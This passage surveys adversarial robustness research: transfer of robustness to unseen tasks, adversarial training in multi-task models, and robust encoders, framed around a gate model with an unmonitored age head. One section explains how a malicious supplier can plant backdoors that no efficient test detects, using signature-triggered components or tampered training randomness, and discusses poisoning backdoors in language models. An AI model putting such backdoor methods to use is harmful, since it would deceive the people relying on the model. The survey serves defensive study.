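If a few tasks leave too many directions free, an obvious remedy is to train adversarially on many different tasks. In *Adversarially Robust Multi-task Representation Learning* (2024), Watkins, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues analyse this approach for models with a shared backbone and linear heads. They prove bounds on how far the error under attack on an unseen task can exceed the best achievable, and conclude that adversarial training on diverse tasks helps when data for the new task is scarce. The setting is close to the gate, but the result depends on having diverse training tasks, which the owner of a gate with one visible task does not have.

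A more recent result is stronger but applies to a narrower setting. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that a single adversarially trained model can come arbitrarily close to the best possible robustness on tasks it has never seen. The model is a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network used in large language models. The user shows it *N* labelled examples of a new task and an input to classify, and the model infers the task from the examples, without separate heads or any change to its weights. The attacker may alter the input but not the examples.

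All the tasks come from one family. Each asks the model to tell two classes apart, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and generates its inputs as

*x* = *y* × *U* × *a*

Here *a* is a list of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution whose mean μ and covariance Σ are the same for every task. The tasks differ only in *U*, a random rotation (possibly with a reflection).

To see what the model has to learn, suppose that the numbers in *a* vary independently, and that number *i* has mean μᵢ and variance λᵢ. Before the rotation, the best linear classifier gives it the weight

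μᵢ / (λᵢ + τ)

where τ is zero if there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's budget. Take one number with mean 1 and variance 1, and another with mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, the best weights are 1 and 10. The classifier relies heavily on the second number because it is so consistent, and a typical input scores 2. But an attacker who can make a change of length 0.51 can move that score by about 5.1, more than enough to flip it. For an attacker of this strength τ is about 1, and the best weights become 0.5 and roughly 0.1. A typical input now scores only 0.51, but the attacker can move the score by just 0.26.

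The correct value of τ is the same for every task in the family, so a model can learn it once, during adversarial training, and use the examples of a new task only to work out the rotation. Protection can therefore extend to a task that played no part in training, but this result depends heavily on what the tasks have in common.

Kumano proves that after adversarial training on *T* tasks, the error under attack on a new task exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

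1/√*T* + 1/*N*

The lowest possible error is what an ideal classifier would achieve with full knowledge of the task. Ordinary training never reaches it, even with unlimited tasks and examples, except in simple cases where the best weights point in the same direction with or without an attacker. The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the new task completely, so it also covers one who cannot see it.

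The proof requires an attack shorter than the mean μ, because a longer one could erase the difference between the two classes. The model also needs enough layers. If the numbers that help separate the classes have ten different variances, ten layers are enough, although a two-layer model did nearly as well in a simulation of this kind. The proof also assumes that training finds the best available weights. Kumano proves that gradual training reaches them only for a restricted two-layer model.

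The theorem's most important restriction is that it covers only a single family of tasks. As Kumano acknowledges, it excludes tasks that have their own means or covariances, and also non-Gaussian inputs. Identifying a visitor and estimating their age are not rotated copies of one problem, so the theorem does not cover the gate. It also does not cover an attacker who tampers with the examples.

Even within the family, the adversarially trained model is less accurate on unaltered inputs, and unlimited data does not remove the difference. It can also need more examples of a new task. To come within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, ordinary prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows with the square root of the number of input features.

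Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with the usual non-linear attention on real photographs, using categories that had not appeared in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and ordinary accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. Protection can extend to unseen tasks even where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. But the new tasks were of the same type as the training tasks, since the model always had to tell two categories of object apart.

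### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The theorems of Nern and colleagues hold even for a backbone from a malicious supplier, as long as the defender knows how far the features can move. If the supplier is honest, a strong attack gives a reasonable estimate of that distance. A malicious supplier may have built in a movement that only they know how to trigger, and the estimate would then be far too low.

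In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a supplier can hide a backdoor in a model from every efficient test. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The model looks normal to anyone who doesn't have the key.

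"Undetectable" has two meanings in their work, depending on what the defender can inspect. In the weaker version, the defender can only submit inputs and see the answers. The supplier can backdoor any classifier by adding a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature, which software normally uses to prove who sent a message. A valid signature activates the backdoor. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

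In the stronger version, the defender has all the weights and the training data and still cannot tell whether the model contains a backdoor. The supplier runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for particular kinds of networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the hardness of detection to networks with several layers. Both versions depend on assumptions from cryptography and related fields that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

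Testing therefore cannot certify that a model from an untrusted supplier is robust. Suppose a training method always produces a classifier with no adversarial examples. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, a supplier can deliver a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example. Retraining does not reliably remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

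These proofs concern a task that the client ordered and can test as much as they like. A client who never checks a task is in an even weaker position. However, the results show only that some backdoors are undetectable, and whether a backdoor can be detected depends partly on how it was planted.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones during training. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant the backdoor this way. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko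 found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The proof does not apply to a supplier who tampers with the random numbers or the weights, as in the 2022 work.

The defender in this proof needs examples of triggered inputs, labelled as such. Kaneko notes that in practice these come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating incidents. Both require somebody to notice a wrong answer. If the backdoor affects only the age estimate and nobody checks ages, the defender is unlikely to collect any.

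Another option is to make the backdoor harmless without looking for it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a form of randomised smoothing that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. Two inputs then get nearly the same output if the difference between them is small compared with the noise, however malicious the model is. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the task. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a trigger that changes the input too much for the guarantee to cover, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate. The defender needs labelled data for the task to check whether the smoothed model is still accurate enough.

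Smoothing also fails if the attacker has corrupted the answers for all the inputs near a target. Suppose the supplier wants the model to give one visitor the wrong age. If the model is wrong for every photograph close to that visitor's, averaging over nearby photographs gives the same wrong age.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Like smoothing, the defence runs the model on other inputs and combines the outputs. It draws those inputs at random from the whole range instead of from near the suspicious input, so the attacker cannot have corrupted the outputs for most of them without making the model visibly inaccurate.

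The method builds on an old idea, self-correction. The simplest case is a linear function over a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic that wraps around at 101. Suppose the correct answer to input *x* is 7*x*, and a supplier delivers a model *g* that it has corrupted only on input 10, where *g* outputs 0 instead of 70. The model is wrong on about 1% of inputs, so a defender who tested it on a few random inputs would probably not notice.

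Instead of using *g*(*x*) directly, the defender picks a random number *r* and calculates

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x* + *r*) − *g*(*r*)

If *g* is correct on both inputs, the result is the right answer, 7(*x* + *r*) − 7*r* = 7*x*. For *x* = 10 and *r* = 55, the model gives *g*(65) = 51 and *g*(55) = 82. The difference is −31, which wraps around to 70, so the defender recovers the correct answer to the corrupted input without knowing that it was corrupted.

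The calculation fails only if it uses the corrupted input, which happens when *r* = 0 or *r* = 10, 2 of the 101 possible values. More generally, *r* is equally likely to be any number, and so is *x* + *r*, even if the attacker chose *x*. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of the inputs, each of the two queries has a 1% chance of using a corrupted input, so *f*(*x*) is wrong at most 2% of the time for every *x*. The defender can repeat the calculation with new values of *r* and take the most common answer. With five repetitions, the chance that three or more are wrong is below 1 in 10,000.

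But this formula works only if the correct function is linear, which the defender has to know in advance. Suppose the task is really to calculate *x*², and the model is perfectly honest. For *x* = 10 and *r* = 55, the formula gives 65² − 55² = 1,200, which wraps around to 89. The correct answer is 100. The "correction" would have ruined a clean model. Squares need a different formula:

*f*(*x*) = 3*g*(*x* + *r*) − 3*g*(*x* + 2*r*) + *g*(*x* + 3*r*)

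This formula also gives the right answer for 7*x*, so a defender who knows only that the task involves no power higher than a square can use it safely. But the formula fails for cubes, and many tasks follow no such formula. A defender who knows nothing about the task cannot tell whether a correction would repair or ruin the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues state that their method requires a model that is accurate on average and correct answers that have a known structure. They do not count accuracy as a security assumption, because the defender can easily check it with a few labelled examples. That is reasonable for a task the defender cares about. For an unmonitored task, the defender has no labelled examples and usually no description of the structure, so they cannot rely on either condition. The person who runs the age head might be able to supply the examples and the description, but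 then somebody is monitoring the task.

Real-valued inputs such as pixels cause a further problem because their range is limited. Adding a random image to a photograph can produce values outside that range. The sum also depends on the photograph the attacker chose, so it isn't equally likely to be any image. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by picking two random points that lie on a straight line with the input. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted range. The defender queries the model at both points, extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer at the original input, and takes the median of several such estimates.

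Extending the line magnifies small errors roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. In the basic version, the error of a model with *n* inputs must usually be no more than 1/(20*n*) of the error the defender will accept in the corrected answer. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so the model would have to be about three million times as precise as the corrected answer. An improved version reduces the magnification if the noise in the true labels is harmless, but for polynomials the magnification grows much faster. The other family they cover is yes-or-no functions with a simple mathematical pattern, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that estimating age from a photograph has any of these structures, and finding wider families that occur in real data is one of the open problems they list.

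No method of this kind can work efficiently for every task. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a task where the correct answer to one input gives no clue to the answer to any other. They prove that a defender who uses *k* labelled examples and *q* queries to the suspicious model can do no better than one who ignores the model and learns from about 2(*k* + *q*) labelled examples. They add that Christiano and colleagues proved something similar in 2024 for defenders who can inspect the weights. A defender can always train a replacement in principle, but this requires labelled data for the task that nobody is checking.

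## Experiments: adversarial training in models with several tasks

Theory leaves open whether adversarial training on a few visible tasks makes the whole backbone robust or only the directions those tasks use. Several groups have trained and attacked multi-task models, but nearly all of them attacked tasks that the training had covered.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the model's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has made the most harmful change the budget allows:

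minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*F*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ]

Researchers call this a min-max problem, because the attacker's maximisation sits inside the developer's minimisation. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change to each image and adjusts it in *K* small steps, much as the forgetting attack does, but to raise the error. For each batch, the developer then updates the weights to reduce the error on the altered images. Each attack step and each weight update needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so this training takes about *K* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

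A multi-task model has a separate error *L*ᵢ for each task, so the developer has to choose tasks twice:

- the practice attack maximises Σ *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*x* + δ)
- the weight update minimises Σ *q*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*x* + δ)

The numbers *p*ᵢ set which tasks the practice attacks target, and the numbers *q*ᵢ set which tasks the model learns to get right on altered images. If the gate's owner trains adversarially on identity alone, both numbers are zero for age.

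### Making the training cheap

The "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues, which Zhe and colleagues cited, works as follows.

1. The developer adds the current change δ to a batch of images and makes one pass forward and backward. The backward pass yields two gradients: how the error depends on the weights, and how it depends on the pixels. Ordinary training computes only the first, but the second costs very little extra.
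2. The developer uses the first gradient to adjust the weights so that the error falls. The second gradient shows how to adjust δ so that the error rises. The developer trims δ to the budget.
3. The developer repeats this on the same batch, *m* times in all, so that the attack has several steps in which to improve.
4. The next batch starts with the δ left over from the last one.

To keep the total number of updates the same, the developer goes through the whole dataset only 1/*m* as many times. Shafahi and colleagues compared the method with seven-step PGD training on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale:

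| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a 20-step attack | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, *m* = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

They also trained a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in under 50 hours on four graphics processors, where an earlier group had used 128. With a budget of 2, the model got 43% of attacked images right, against almost none for an ordinary model, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76% to 64%. With a budget of 4, free training reached 31.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which took about three and a half times as long.

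Faster methods have since overtaken free adversarial training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) pointed out that free training still needed more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, when ordinary training could take minutes. Training on single-step attacks is a common way to save more time, but it risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist the single-step attack and suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. *SORA* describes a newer method meant to avoid this problem. Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) trained its robust models with it to study whether such models help attackers fool other models.

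The speed of the training method makes little difference for hidden tasks, because free training approximates the same min-max problem as PGD training, and a developer who uses it on a multi-task model still has to choose *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ. The multi-task experiments below use PGD-based training.

### Do extra tasks make a model more robust?

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that learning more tasks is enough to make a model harder to attack. If they are right, the visible tasks give a hidden task some protection even without a defence.

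Their theory concerns small changes to the input. The most that such a change can raise the error is roughly ε times the length of the error's gradient. If the attacker targets the average error over *M* tasks, the gradient is the average of *M* separate gradients. When those point in unrelated directions they partly cancel, and Mao and colleagues prove that the model's vulnerability is then proportional to 1/√*M*. They also give a formula for related tasks. If every pair of gradients has the same correlation ρ, it simplifies to

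√((1 + (*M* − 1)ρ) / *M*)

With four unrelated tasks, the model is half as vulnerable as with one. If the correlation between the tasks is 0.5, the model is 79% as vulnerable, and if the correlation is 1, the extra tasks don't make it less vulnerable.

However, this result assumes an attacker who wants to damage all the tasks together. An attacker who wants to damage only the age estimate can follow that task's gradient, and nothing cancels it. Mao and colleagues recognise that attacks on a single task are more effective against that task, and they tested these attacks separately.

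For this test, Mao and colleagues used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs labelled for many tasks. They trained a single-task model for each of 11 tasks, then 110 models that each paired a main task with an auxiliary one. They gave the auxiliary task a tenth or a hundredth of the main task's weight. Under a 50-step PGD attack on the main task with a budget of 4, 90 of the 110 models did better than the single-task model, and the average relative improvement was 10.23%. The comparison somewhat favours the two-task models, because they tried both weights for each pair and kept the model that did better under attack.

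The gains were too small to serve as a defence. Mao and colleagues also used Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. One of its tasks is segmentation, which means labelling every pixel with the kind of object it belongs to. Segmentation is scored from 0 to 100 by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. A single-task model scored 48.58 on unaltered images and 5.04 under Houdini, an attack that targets this score directly. Auxiliary tasks raised the score under attack by only 1.2 points.

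Adversarial training helped far more. It raised the same network's score under the Houdini attack to 17.05, though the score on unaltered images fell to 41.95. When Mao and colleagues added depth estimation to the adversarial training, the two scores rose to 19.45 and 43.27. An extra task can therefore strengthen an existing defence. But in all these runs the training attacks targeted segmentation, and the model learned from segmentation labels, so the results don't show what happens to a task that the training leaves out.

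### The replication

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on a larger scale. They trained 935 models on combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks and attacked them with 25-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. They confirmed that extra tasks helped when the budget limited the overall length of the change, but extra tasks did not reliably help when it limited the change to each pixel, particularly at budgets above 4/255. With the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the multi-task models were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the corresponding single-task models.

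The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both limited the change to each pixel, but Mao and colleagues used a limit of 4 in their main single-task tests, which is below the range where Ghamizi and colleagues found the benefit least reliable. Mao and colleagues also gave the auxiliary tasks much less weight, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in their main experiments.

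Even in the replication, adding a task often reduced vulnerability. Ghamizi and colleagues report results for every pairing of five tasks, measuring vulnerability as the relative increase in a task's error under attack. In 11 of the 20 combinations of main task and partner, the main task was less vulnerable than it was alone. Every partner made segmentation more vulnerable and the estimation of surface angles less vulnerable.

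Some of the apparent benefit disappeared under a stronger attack. Ghamizi and colleagues paired depth estimation with segmentation. When they weighted the two tasks equally, PGD increased the depth error by 5.74 times its original value. With weights tuned for the pair, the increase was only 1.25 times. Under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size during the attack, the increases were 17.17 times with equal weights and 18.27 times with tuned weights. The tuned weights had masked the gradient without making the model more robust.

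The choice of attack could even reverse the result. One task was to find occlusion edges, the outlines where one object hides part of another. Under PGD, its error rose by 22.57 times when the model learned the task alone and by 12.93 to 19.29 times when it also learned a second task. Under Auto-PGD, the increase was 81.77 times alone and 135.4 to 171.8 times with a second task. Mao and colleagues did not use Auto-PGD, so some of the gains they measured may depend on the choice of attack.

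Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how fragile each one is. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task to the set under attack raises the vulnerability by at most about

ε × (average gradient length of the new task + largest average gradient length among the old tasks)

A developer can therefore look for partner tasks that make the main task more robust. Ghamizi and colleagues found that the results of task combinations on a small backbone predicted their results on a larger one, with a correlation of 0.94. But this search needs labelled data for the main task. The gate's owner could find out which visible tasks protect the age estimate only by measuring its errors, which means monitoring it.

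### Sharing helps attacks spread

A third group, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), took up the dispute in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning* (this is not the Zhang of *BadMerging*). They write that the replication overturned the 2020 result. Ghamizi and colleagues make a weaker claim, saying that they tone it down.

Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the backbone the tasks shared, from none to all five blocks of layers. They tested segmentation, depth estimation and surface angles on NYUv2, a collection of indoor scenes. They attacked one task at a time and divided the average damage to the other two by the damage to the target. For attacks on segmentation, this ratio rose from 0.02 with separate networks to 0.46 with a fully shared backbone. For attacks on surface angles it rose from 0.17 to 0.53, and for attacks on depth from 0.10 to 0.15.

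An attacker who damages a visible task is therefore more likely to damage a hidden one too. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that sharing makes models less robust overall, but their results on this are mixed. They designed an attack on all tasks at once, which divides each task's gradient by that task's error so that no single task dominates. On NYUv2, the stronger version of this attack worsened performance by an average of 87.58% with separate networks and 108.57% with a fully shared backbone. On Taskonomy, the average damage was greater with separate networks (270.25%) than with a shared backbone (192.85%).

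### A selective attack on defended models

The attacks so far make no effort to spare the other tasks. Guo and colleagues tested their task-selective attack, which does, on adversarially trained models. In the manual version, the attacker finds the weights for the spared tasks by trial and error. The automatic version changes them at every step of the attack:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ − λᵢ × (*L*ᵢ(*x* + δ) − *L*ᵢ(*x*))

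If the error on task *i* has risen, the task's weight becomes more negative and the next step does more to reduce the error. Once the error returns to its original level, the algorithm reduces λᵢ so that the weight settles.

The table shows the results for a budget of 8/255, using the manual version on NYUv2 and the automatic version on Cityscapes. Higher is better for segmentation scores, but the other three rows show errors, so lower is better there. Part segmentation labels the parts of objects, and disparity is a measure of depth. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of the damage that adversarial training removed.

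| Task under attack | No attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Damage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUv2: segmentation | 46.56 | 12.96 | 27.45 | 43% |
| NYUv2: depth error | 40.57 | 229.64 | 69.60 | 85% |
| NYUv2: surface angle error | 23.41 | 66.60 | 35.27 | 73% |
| Cityscapes: segmentation | 54.20 | 10.02 | 28.69 | 42% |
| Cityscapes: part segmentation | 51.82 | 12.22 | 30.62 | 46% |
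| Cityscapes: disparity error | 81.51 | 1008.44 | 122.42 | 96% |

Adversarial training removed most of the damage to the depth, angle and disparity estimates but less than half of the damage to segmentation. When Guo and colleagues limited the overall length of the change instead of the change to each pixel, training removed only about 35% of the damage to segmentation at the largest budget.

The attack also stayed selective against the defended NYUv2 model. The segmentation score fell to 27.45, but the depth error was 39.87 and the angle error 22.86, both slightly better than the scores listed for unaltered images. An owner who monitored only those last two tasks would still have had no warning.

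These results are weaker evidence about hidden tasks than they might seem. The attacker has access to every head and the correct answers for the target task. An attacker without this information should do no better if both search equally well, so the experiment is a harsh test of the defence. But it cannot show how much of the remaining damage an attack such as the forgetting attack could do.

It is also unclear which tasks the training covered, because Guo and colleagues describe it only as PGD-based adversarial training. They don't say which tasks the practice attacks targeted, which labels the model learned from or what budget they used in training. If the training covered all three tasks, as seems likely, every target was a task the defence was built for. The figures would then measure how well adversarial training protects a known task from a selective attacker.

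The scores on unaltered images are also doubtful, because they are identical for the defended and undefended models, to two decimal places, on all six tasks. Adversarial training usually lowers these scores. It reduced the segmentation score of Mao and colleagues' network from 48.58 to 41.95, and Zhang and colleagues' NYUv2 model lost even more. Guo and colleagues may have copied the undefended scores into the tables for the defended models. If so, the drop from 46.56 to 27.45 is partly due to the training, and the attack did less harm than it appears to. The comparison between the two models under attack would still be valid.

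Some of the other numbers are hard to explain. The supplement repeats the NYUv2 test with a closely related attack. At 4/255, this attack raises the defended model's depth error to 60.59 (manual) or 62.32 (automatic). At 8/255, the errors are 39.60 and 38.82, slightly better than with no attack. An attacker with a larger budget can always make the smaller change, so a well-run attack should not get weaker as the budget grows. The 39.60 could be a misprint for 69.60, the figure in the main results, but the 38.82 has no such obvious explanation. On Cityscapes, the defended model's segmentation score under the manual attack was also higher at 8/255 (32.56) than at 4/255 (30.29). Either the search missed stronger attacks, and the defence protects less than the table suggests, or the models tested at the two budgets were trained differently.

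For both collections and both ways of limiting the change, adversarial training weakens the selective attack but does not stop it. This broad finding is much more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Leaving a task out of the training

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing an omitted task in a multi-task model. They trained separate versions of the fully shared NYUv2 model on practice attacks against different tasks, then attacked each version through each task with a budget of 8. The figures are the average percentage by which performance worsened across all three tasks.

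| Target of the practice attacks | Attack on segmentation | Attack on surface angles | Attack on depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 46.65 | 53.36 | 105.74 |
| Segmentation only | 14.67 | 6.60 | 16.70 |
| Surface angles only | 20.20 | 10.61 | 25.52 |
| Depth only | 16.60 | 8.41 | 14.12 |
| All three, summed | 13.21 | 6.26 | 13.16 |

Training on segmentation attacks protected the model from a depth attack almost as well as training on depth attacks did, and protected it from a surface-angle attack better than training on surface-angle attacks did. Training on surface-angle attacks was the least useful, but it still removed about three quarters of the damage from the depth attack. This supports the idea that adversarial training makes much of the backbone more stable, including in directions that the training attacks did not target.

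However, the training did not leave any task out completely. In the published algorithm, every training image comes with the correct answers for all the tasks, and the developer updates the model on the altered images. So the model trained on segmentation attacks also learned to give the right depths for images altered to disrupt segmentation. In the sums above, *p*ᵢ was zero for depth but *q*ᵢ was not. If the gate's owner trained only on identity, both would be zero for the other tasks.

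The averages also don't show how much each task was affected. The attack on depth may have harmed depth much more than the other two tasks. The defended models also had less performance to lose. Their segmentation scores on unaltered images were between 14.53 and 18.10, compared with 25.88 without adversarial training, and Zhang and colleagues measured the damage relative to each model's own starting point.

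When they repeated the experiment with single-step attacks, average performance on unaltered images fell by only 3.58% to 5.54%, instead of 13.75% to 16.53%. Practice attacks on segmentation reduced the damage done by an attack on depth from 38.91% to 7.20%. But the test attacks were also single-step, and Shafahi and colleagues note that training on single-step attacks tends to protect only against such attacks. A multi-step attack might therefore do far more damage to these models.

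A study of robots does leave the target tasks out of the adversarial training. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) concerns policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Each policy specialises in one set of tasks. The experiment takes the update that defensive training produced for one policy and applies it to another, with no adversarial training on the second policy's tasks. Under an attack on both of the robot's cameras, an update learned on a set called Spatial had these effects on two other sets:

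| Set of tasks | Success without the defence | With the update from Spatial | With several updates merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 68.6% | 79.4% |

The way of merging mattered. Simply averaging the updates gave 76.6% and 62.0%, worse than using the one from Spatial alone.

These are large gains for tasks that the defensive training never covered. But all the sets involve a robot handling objects, so they probably have more in common than identifying a visitor and estimating their age do. The policies are also separate models, each with its own copy of the update, and the defender has to know about a target policy to apply the update to it. The gate has one backbone, and the owner would have to hope that training it for identity also protects a head that was left out of the training.

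No published experiment seems to have tested that directly, by training a multi-task model with both *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ set to zero for one task and then attacking that task's head. Experiments on robust encoders come closer, because users add new tasks to these encoders after adversarial training.

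## Experiments: robust encoders and tasks added later

People who harden and publish an encoder do not know what tasks others will build on it. In the notation of the multi-task experiments, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are zero for every later task, because those tasks do not exist yet. A later user can freeze the encoder and train a new head on ordinary images, without making any adversarial examples. If the new task resists attacks far better than it would on an ordinary encoder, the protection came from training that did not use that task. Experiments of this kind are the largest body of evidence close to the hidden-task question.

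These experiments differ from the gate in two ways. The later user usually brings a new kind of image as well as a new question, whereas the gate's questions are all about the same photographs. In several of the experiments, the attacker also has the new head and the correct answers. Both differences make the experiments harder for the defence, so a defence that fails them might still stop an attacker who cannot see the head.

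### One encoder, three new tasks

Nern and colleagues tested their theorems on two public encoders, one adversarially trained on ImageNet and the other on CIFAR-100. The ImageNet encoder comes from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), which found that such encoders match or beat ordinary ones on 12 new classification tasks and on finding and outlining objects. That finding is about accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't show whether the encoders would also resist attacks on the new tasks.

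Nern and colleagues froze each encoder and trained linear heads for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene, such as forests, glaciers and streets) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing). The attacker used 20-step PGD on the whole model, including the new head. The budget was 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder and 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

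| Encoder | New task | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Sensitivity score | Photographs that meet the condition of Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 2.75 | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 15.7 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 53.2 | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 1.05 | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 | 13.4% |
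| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 2.11 | 10.1% |

With the ImageNet encoder, the scene task kept nearly all of its accuracy under attack, while the clothing task lost all of its accuracy. Ordinary accuracy did not predict this difference, since all three heads scored between 87% and 92%.

The sensitivity score is the average distance that an attacker can move the features. It was 1.27 on ImageNet photographs, and about twice as high on Intel Image, 12 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 42 times as high on Fashion-MNIST. Because the score needs no labels, a developer could have used it to predict which tasks would fail before training any heads.

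Nern and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance between the new images and the ones the encoder trained on. Their own data preparation added to that distance. They enlarged CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 images to 256 × 256 pixels for the ImageNet encoder, which leaves blocks of identical pixels that real photographs rarely contain. Enlarging the images only to 128 × 128 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. The sensitivity score differed clearly between the scene and clothing tasks, but it is a rough guide, because it fell only from 15.7 to 12.7 when robust accuracy rose by 41 points.

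A more controlled test used the CIFAR-100 encoder on increasingly blurred copies of CIFAR-100. The strongest blur raised the score from 0.835 to 1.195 and cut robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%. Ordinary accuracy fell much less, from 67.3% to 63.9%.

This is mildly encouraging for the gate. If the owner hardens the backbone on photographs from the entrance, the age head will receive the same kind of photograph, so the problem that ruined the clothing task should not arise.

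### The new task's margins

Stable features are not enough to protect a new task that needs fine distinctions. Of the three tasks tested on the CIFAR-100 encoder, CIFAR-10 had the lowest sensitivity score, slightly below the encoder's score on its training dataset. Yet CIFAR-10 also had the lowest robust accuracy and the largest drop in accuracy under attack, at 28.7 points compared with 21.7 for Intel Image.

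The likely reason is that CIFAR-10 has smaller margins. An attacker could move the features about equally far on both tasks, but twice as many of the scene photographs were far enough from a decision boundary to meet the condition of Theorem 2. The CIFAR-10 head was right only 70.9% of the time even without an attack, which suggests that many of its images lay close to a boundary. Unlike the sensitivity score, a hidden task's margins depend on its head, so nobody can know them without examining that head.

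Every image that met the condition was still classified correctly under attack, as the theorem predicts, but so were many images that did not meet it. On the CIFAR-100 encoder, less than a fifth of the clothing images that stayed correct met the condition. An owner who relied on the condition alone would substantially underestimate the protection.

The theory also suggests that attacks should raise the error less when the head has smaller weights. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights in the CIFAR-10 head on this encoder, an attack raised the error by 0.46 instead of 0.74. This is weaker support than it looks, because the error they used depends on how confident the model is. Shrinking every weight by the same factor can reduce this increase without changing any of the model's answers. They don't report robust accuracy for the new heads.

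### How much protection carries over?

The idea of inheriting robustness is older than the theorems. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, trained new heads on frozen encoders, using only ordinary images. (This is a separate paper from the one on free adversarial training, though it uses that method for its ImageNet encoder.)

Their most informative test for the hidden-task question split CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 classes. They trained an encoder adversarially on one set, then trained a new head for each set. Under a 20-step attack with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, robust accuracy was 25.16% on the classes the encoder had trained on and 15.86% on the others, roughly three fifths as high. With an ordinary encoder, it was 0.00% on both. The images all come from the same collection, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect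 of changing the task.

Less robustness carried over when the data changed more. A CIFAR-10 head on a robust ImageNet encoder reached 22.66% accuracy under attack with a budget of 5, compared with 0.01% on an ordinary encoder. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 itself reached 53.11%, more than twice the accuracy of the defence built without that task.

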